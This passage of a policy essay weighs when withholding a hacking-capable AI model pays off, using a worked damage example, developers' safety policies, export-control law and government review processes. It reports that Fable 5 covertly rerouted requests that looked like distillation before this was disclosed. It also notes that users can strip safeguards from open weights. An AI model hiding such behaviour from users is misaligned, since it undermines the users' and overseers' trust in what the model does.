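Attackers differ in how quickly they can replace a withheld model. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model in its first month, withholding it no longer keeps it from that service. But releasing the model would also give it to every ransomware group, and those groups might otherwise have waited half a year. A short substitution time for states is therefore a poor reason to release a model if the developer mainly fears criminals.

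### How much harm a delay prevents

The second step treats a postponed harm as no harm. Security researchers, by contrast, often give a vendor about 90 days to repair a software flaw they have found before publishing the details, even though a criminal could find the same flaw in the meantime.

Still, a delay achieves little if attackers then do the same damage over the same number of months, only starting later. It reduces harm when defenders use the time to repair their systems, so that attackers find less to exploit once they get a substitute.

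A small example shows how much depends on this. All the figures are invented. Suppose attackers with the model would do $100 million of extra damage a month while every flaw is still open, and that the damage falls in proportion as defenders repair the flaws. If all defenders have the model, they repair 10% of the original flaws each month. The total damage from the day attackers get the model is then:

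total damage = monthly damage with all flaws open × (share of flaws still open)² / (2 × share repaired per month)

(The monthly damage falls in a straight line to zero, so the total is the area of a triangle.)

If the developer releases the model at once, the damage comes to $500 million. Suppose it instead withholds the model for four months from everyone except selected defenders, who repair 5% of the flaws a month. When an open-weight substitute arrives at the end of the four months, 80% of the flaws are still unrepaired. All defenders then have a good model, and they repair 10% a month. The damage comes to $320 million, so the delay prevents $180 million. If honest users lose $25 million for each month without the model, the delay costs them $100 million and is worth it.

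| Case, each with a four-month delay | Damage if released at once | Damage if withheld | Prevented | Cost to honest users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders repair 5% a month | 500 | 320 | 180 | 100 | +80 |
| They repair only 2% a month | 500 | 423 | 77 | 100 | −23 |
| Monthly damage is $40 million | 200 | 128 | 72 | 100 | −28 |
| Half the damage comes from attackers who already have a substitute | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

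(Figures in millions of dollars.)

In every row, attackers who have to wait need four months to replace the model, yet only the first delay is worthwhile. In the last row, attackers who already have a substitute benefit from the delay, because most defenders are working without the model and repairs are slower. With these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if such attackers account for less than about 22% of the potential damage. R Street's conclusion would be right in a case like this, though it would need much better evidence of which attackers already have a substitute.

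Some dangers, such as biological weapons, don't fade as defenders work, because no software update protects people from them. According to Just Security, sharing a model with defenders works unusually well for hacking because attackers and the people who repair flaws use the same skill to find them. Where the monthly risk stays constant, each month of delay removes a month of that risk. A four-month delay could then be very valuable if the possible harm is large enough, even if defenders achieve nothing in the meantime.

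The number of actors who gain the ability at once matters too. Twenty gangs that get a model on the same day can overwhelm the people who respond to attacks, even if those people might have coped had the gangs got it over the course of a year. But an open-weight release by a rival also gives all of the gangs the ability at once. Withholding a model then delays the surge in attacks but doesn't reduce the harm unless defenders have used the time to prepare.

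### What release does to the next model

General release also exposes the model to distillation. If distillation shortens the wait for a substitute for the developer's next model, the calculation should include that disadvantage. In the illustrative estimate for a state agency, losing access to a teacher model lengthened the median wait by about a month.

A developer may not have to withhold the whole model to get this benefit. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same base model as Mythos but passes risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable 5 also rerouted requests that looked like distillation, and Anthropic didn't tell users at first. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible two days after the release. Z.ai's failure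 to get useful cyber answers from Fable 5 suggests that a restricted release can protect a particular ability, though less well against student models trained on harmless answers in a neighbouring field.

### Who pays for the delay

The third step is the strongest. R Street Institute gives the example of a bank and an attacker who have the same model. The bank can run it on its own source code and fix the flaws it finds, while the attacker has to search from outside. Equal access would therefore favour the bank. This should hold for a large bank that writes its own software. A hospital that runs old programs from several vendors depends on those vendors for repairs, whatever model it has.

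CEPS sees the lag of about six months between closed and open models as useful time for defenders, but objects that access went first to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had to petition Anthropic for weeks to get access. These complaints are good reasons to admit more defenders sooner, but they don't establish that everyone should have the model. Each added organisation also makes a leak more likely.

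The Stimson Center worries that efforts to restrict models distract from repairing the systems those models could attack. It concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos Preview may have been right, but points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the cybersecurity agency CISA while Washington was tightening control over models. In the example above, a cut like this would probably lower the repair rate, which would make withholding a model less valuable.

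Nathan Lambert opposed general restrictions on open-weight models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But he called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a closed model's ability "a total blessing", and his case partly depends on it. So although his case resembles the argument for release, it does not support that argument's fourth step.

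He also expected cost to limit who could use an open equivalent. He guessed that a model like Mythos would need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $300,000 a month. By the earlier estimate for sixteen chips, running GLM-5.3 costs about $23,000 a month. The delay was shorter and the cost lower than he had assumed. His other reasons don't depend on those figures. He argued that strong open models help outsiders judge how dangerous a closed one is, and that a country that bans them loses influence while other countries keep publishing theirs. But he conceded that hacking might be the ability that makes it hard to defend publishing weights above some level.

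Someone can accept the first three steps and still resist the fourth, because a developer has options between keeping a model to itself and publishing the weights. It can give more defenders access, sell a version with some functions removed, or report the flaws the model finds. Publishing the weights is the only one of these choices the developer can't reverse, so it needs a stronger argument than selling a restricted version does.

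### What developers' frameworks allow

Several developers have already written a version of the argument into their safety policies. The policies use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to a given baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies were prepared to use rivals' models as that baseline.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is easy to meet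 when the other developer has published its model's weights. Users can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, for example, so almost any working filter would be stronger.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, applies the idea to protecting weights. Google may lower its security level if a model's abilities aren't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". This makes some sense, since a thief has little reason to steal what anyone can download. But a thief can also learn methods from stolen weights that would help with the next model.

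Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if the feared event "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model is essential, so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

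They also list conditions under which weaker safeguards would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because two models can have complementary strengths. And if all other developers lower their safeguards to match the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for the industry.

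All three clauses concern models that already exist. None of the quoted wording lets a developer relax its safeguards because it expects a rival to catch up in four months.

In earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, dates from July and still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

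*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is true, but a commitment that lapses when a rival gets close gives the least protection when competition is strongest.

### Pacing within a lead

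Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied similar reasoning to whole countries in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that any slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slow down by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first.

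Qian replies that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. The people she asked in Washington had no clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. She argues that fear of losing keeps the debate going even though benchmarks consistently put Chinese models behind. People cite China's talent, though 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, or its electricity, though abundant power can't replace missing chips. If any lead can be called too small, people can always argue against slowing down by saying "get ahead first."

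Her evidence mostly concerns general ability, where the lead is clearer than it was for browser exploits in August. But her question is fair, and a government could answer it in advance by naming the task, the rival and the number of months that would justify a delay. Without such a number, people can cite the same four-month lead as a reason to race or as proof that withholding is futile.

Amodei's limit also applies less to withholding a finished model than to slowing research. A developer can withhold one model while it trains the next, and rivals have fewer answers to copy in the meantime. However, the developer loses revenue that would have paid for research.

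### Two government tests

American export law has long provided for reviewing whether a control still makes sense once foreigners can get the item elsewhere. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can find "foreign availability" for an item controlled for national security reasons. An item of comparable quality must be available in fact from a non-American source, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. An exporter who asks for such a finding must supply evidence, such as foreign manufacturers' catalogues and manuals.

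A positive finding normally ends the control. The president can keep it for national security reasons, but then has to negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply. If those talks fail, the control lapses after six months, or after 18 months if the president extends the deadline.

In 2015 the Commerce Department dropped its export control on certain plasma etchers, machines that cut fine structures into chips. It had found that China could get comparable ones from a Chinese manufacturer. That finding covered only a fixed level of technology, so the department could still restrict more advanced etching equipment, as it did in 2023.

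If the Commerce Department had applied this test to Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, the control would have stayed in place until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. An equivalent expected within a few months wouldn't have counted. The test also covers quantity, which a comparison of benchmark scores leaves out. For a downloadable model, sufficient quantity would mean enough chips to run it.

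American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a software flaw they have found or keep it secret for spying and law enforcement. The White House's 2017 charter for the process asks them to look ahead. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what damage those others could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. If the agencies keep a flaw secret, they review that decision every year.

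Two studies from 2017 estimate how often others find the same software flaw. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published by RAND, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that were unknown to vendors when the exploits were collected. For a given stockpile, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock*, published by Harvard, examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android phones and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found at least twice within a year.

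RAND's figure covers flaws that a private group had kept for its own use, whereas Harvard's covers flaws that people reported to vendors, which may be easier to find. RAND's figure also misses any of those flaws that another secretive group found and kept.

If flaws are rediscovered at a constant rate, RAND's estimate implies about a 2% chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within 143 days, the time until GLM-5.3's weights came out. Harvard's estimate implies a 6% to 8% chance. A withheld model seems much easier to replace than a secret flaw was to rediscover in 2017. Both studies predate models that can search for thousands of flaws, so the rates are probably higher now. If two models find many of the same flaws, an agency that relies on the old figures will keep flaws secret for too long.

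In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a high chance of rediscovery is a strong reason to disclose a flaw, because disclosure lets the vendor remove it. Releasing a model removes no flaws and gives attackers the same tool as defenders. Telling vendors about the flaws the model has found is closer to disclosure, and a developer can do that without releasing the model. A yearly review would also be too slow for a model that may have a substitute within five months.

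### Who reviews a release in December 2026

Developers still make most release decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may review the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the panel makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the decision.

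OpenAI applied that framework to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classed the model as its first at the highest level of cyber danger, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the replacement by early December.

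Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and its current policy provides for outside experts to review them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up. It had dropped its promise to pause development nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published on 30 November, Amodei writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

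Governments also review some models. CAISI has agreements with several developers to test models before release, and UK AISI tests some too. The Stimson Center reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. CEPS wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

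None of these procedures appears to require an estimate of substitution time. OpenAI's comes closest, because its panel must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", which means dangerous models that other developers have already deployed and the safeguards on them. A reviewer who follows that rule may treat a model as unmatched even if an equivalent will be available for download in four months. If an equivalent already exists, the rule doesn't require the reviewer to ask which attackers can run it.
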